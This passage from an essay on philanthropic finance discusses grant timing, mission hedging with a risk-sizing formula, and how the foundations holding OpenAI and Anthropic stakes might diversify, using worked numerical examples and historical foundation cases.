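Funders may also wait because they have nothing good to fund yet. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, calls it "hard" to put charitable money to work. A charity that receives ten times its usual budget can't hire ten times as many good people in a year. Charities need time to prepare for growth, which is a reason to give them smaller amounts early. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is already building a supply of mobile phones for future recipients. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving says it wants to spend faster.

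### Mission hedging

A foundation can also choose investments that pay most when its cause most needs money, a strategy known as mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued, for instance, that a foundation fighting pollution might do best by owning more shares in polluters. If those companies prosper, pollution increases, but the foundation also has more money to fight it.

For a foundation that can trade continuously, the best holding is Merton's formula with one extra term:

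f = (m + c) / (gamma × s²)

Gamma measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful to the cause. The new term, c, is the covariance between the share's return and changes in need, which equals their correlation multiplied by the volatility of each. A foundation should hold more of the share than an ordinary investor would if c is positive, and less if c is negative.

With a gamma of 4, the standard example gives a best holding of 25% when c is zero. If need has a volatility of 30%, the best holding rises to 44% when need's correlation with shares is 0.5 and falls to 6% when it is −0.5. A university whose students need more financial aid in every recession faces a negative correlation, which is one more reason to question the 75% that endowments keep in risky assets.

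The effect can be even larger for a single bet on a growth acceleration. A donor who cares about the logarithm of wealth and thinks an acceleration has a 10% chance should invest 2% of the fund in the asset that gains 500% in an acceleration and loses half its value otherwise. If a dollar does three times as much good in an acceleration, the donor should bet as if the chance were 25% (0.3 / 1.2) and invest 35%. If a dollar does only a third as much good, the donor should invest nothing.

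One good objection is that c is a guess, because nobody can measure how the need for AI safety research has moved with share prices over a long enough period. The money may also arrive too late, since a foundation can't fund five years of research with gains from shares that rise five months before a crisis. Chen's model suggests that other worried investors may already have bid up AI shares, which would lower m. A foundation that profits from a company may also become reluctant to criticise it.

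The right investments for a donor also depend on what other donors hold. If people with AI wealth already provide most of a cause's funding, that funding rises and falls with AI shares whatever a small donor does. The small donor helps the cause more by holding assets other than AI shares, because the cause would be short of money after an AI crash.

### Foundations that own one AI company

These questions have become urgent because the AI boom has created some of the largest charitable funds in history, with nearly all their wealth in one company. A tax filing values the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. The stake consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8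 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it had only just received most of this wealth.

The OpenAI Foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal about 0.6% of its assets. A 5% annual payout, the standard for private foundations, would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation and doesn't have to meet it.

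Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, has put 846.8 million of them into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values them at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Two trading days earlier they were worth $82 billion. The company's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't legally binding. Employees can't sell or donate most of their shares for up to 180 days, so for now neither they nor the charities waiting for the money can protect themselves against a fall in the share price.

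Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value. This is the reverse of rebalancing, because the fund receives more shares after the price rises. The fund might make payments to workers harmed by AI, so the arrangement resembles a mission hedge. The hedge works only if Anthropic is one of the AI companies that succeed. If a rival's AI displaced the workers, need would rise while the fund's shares fell in value, and holding shares in a mix of AI companies would protect the fund better.

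OpenAI tied its foundation to the company so the foundation would have more to give if OpenAI succeeds, Taylor writes in *Built to benefit everyone*. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition critical of this link, wants the foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

Under the sizing formula, the best proportion of the foundation's money to keep in the company depends heavily on the cause, as the table shows. The table assumes that the company's shares have a volatility of 50% and an average excess return of 10%, a generous figure, and that the foundation keeps the rest of its money in cash. Need is also assumed to have a volatility of 50%.

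| How need moves with the share price | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with it (correlation 0.5) | 90% | 45% |
| Unrelated | 40% | 20% |
| Falls with it (correlation −0.25) | 15% | 7.5% |

A foundation has good reason to keep almost all its assets in one AI company only if its cause needs much more money when that company does well, and if extra money loses usefulness slowly as spending grows. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include disease research and the harms of AI, but there is no obvious reason why disease research would need more money when OpenAI's share price rises.

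A foundation with all its money in one company gains the most from the first shares it sells. If its gamma (risk aversion) is 1 and its best holding is 40%, keeping everything in the company is as bad as losing 4.5% of the fund every year, which would be more than $3 billion a year for a $74 billion fund. Selling half the stake reduces the equivalent loss to about 0.1% a year. With a gamma of 2, selling half reduces it from 16% a year to a little over 2%.

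Selling that many shares takes time. Anthropic's fund holds almost as many shares as the 980 million the company sold in its entire listing. A foundation that sold a fifth of its remaining shares every year would still have about a third of them after five years, and a crash could easily come before then. A schedule fixed in advance at least stops the trustees from waiting for a better price and makes it harder for traders to interpret each sale as bad news.

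Fear of losing control is a weaker reason not to sell shares than it seems. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that under its agreement with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation can sell shares without losing control of the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders can give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help decide how the controlling votes are cast.

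Foundations that kept a single company's shares have had very different results. The Novo Nordisk Foundation became one of the world's richest charities because it kept control of a drug maker whose weight-loss medicines succeeded. The company's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, however. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent when the internet boom ended. Its assets fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to under $5 billion in 2002, and it had to cut grants and staff.
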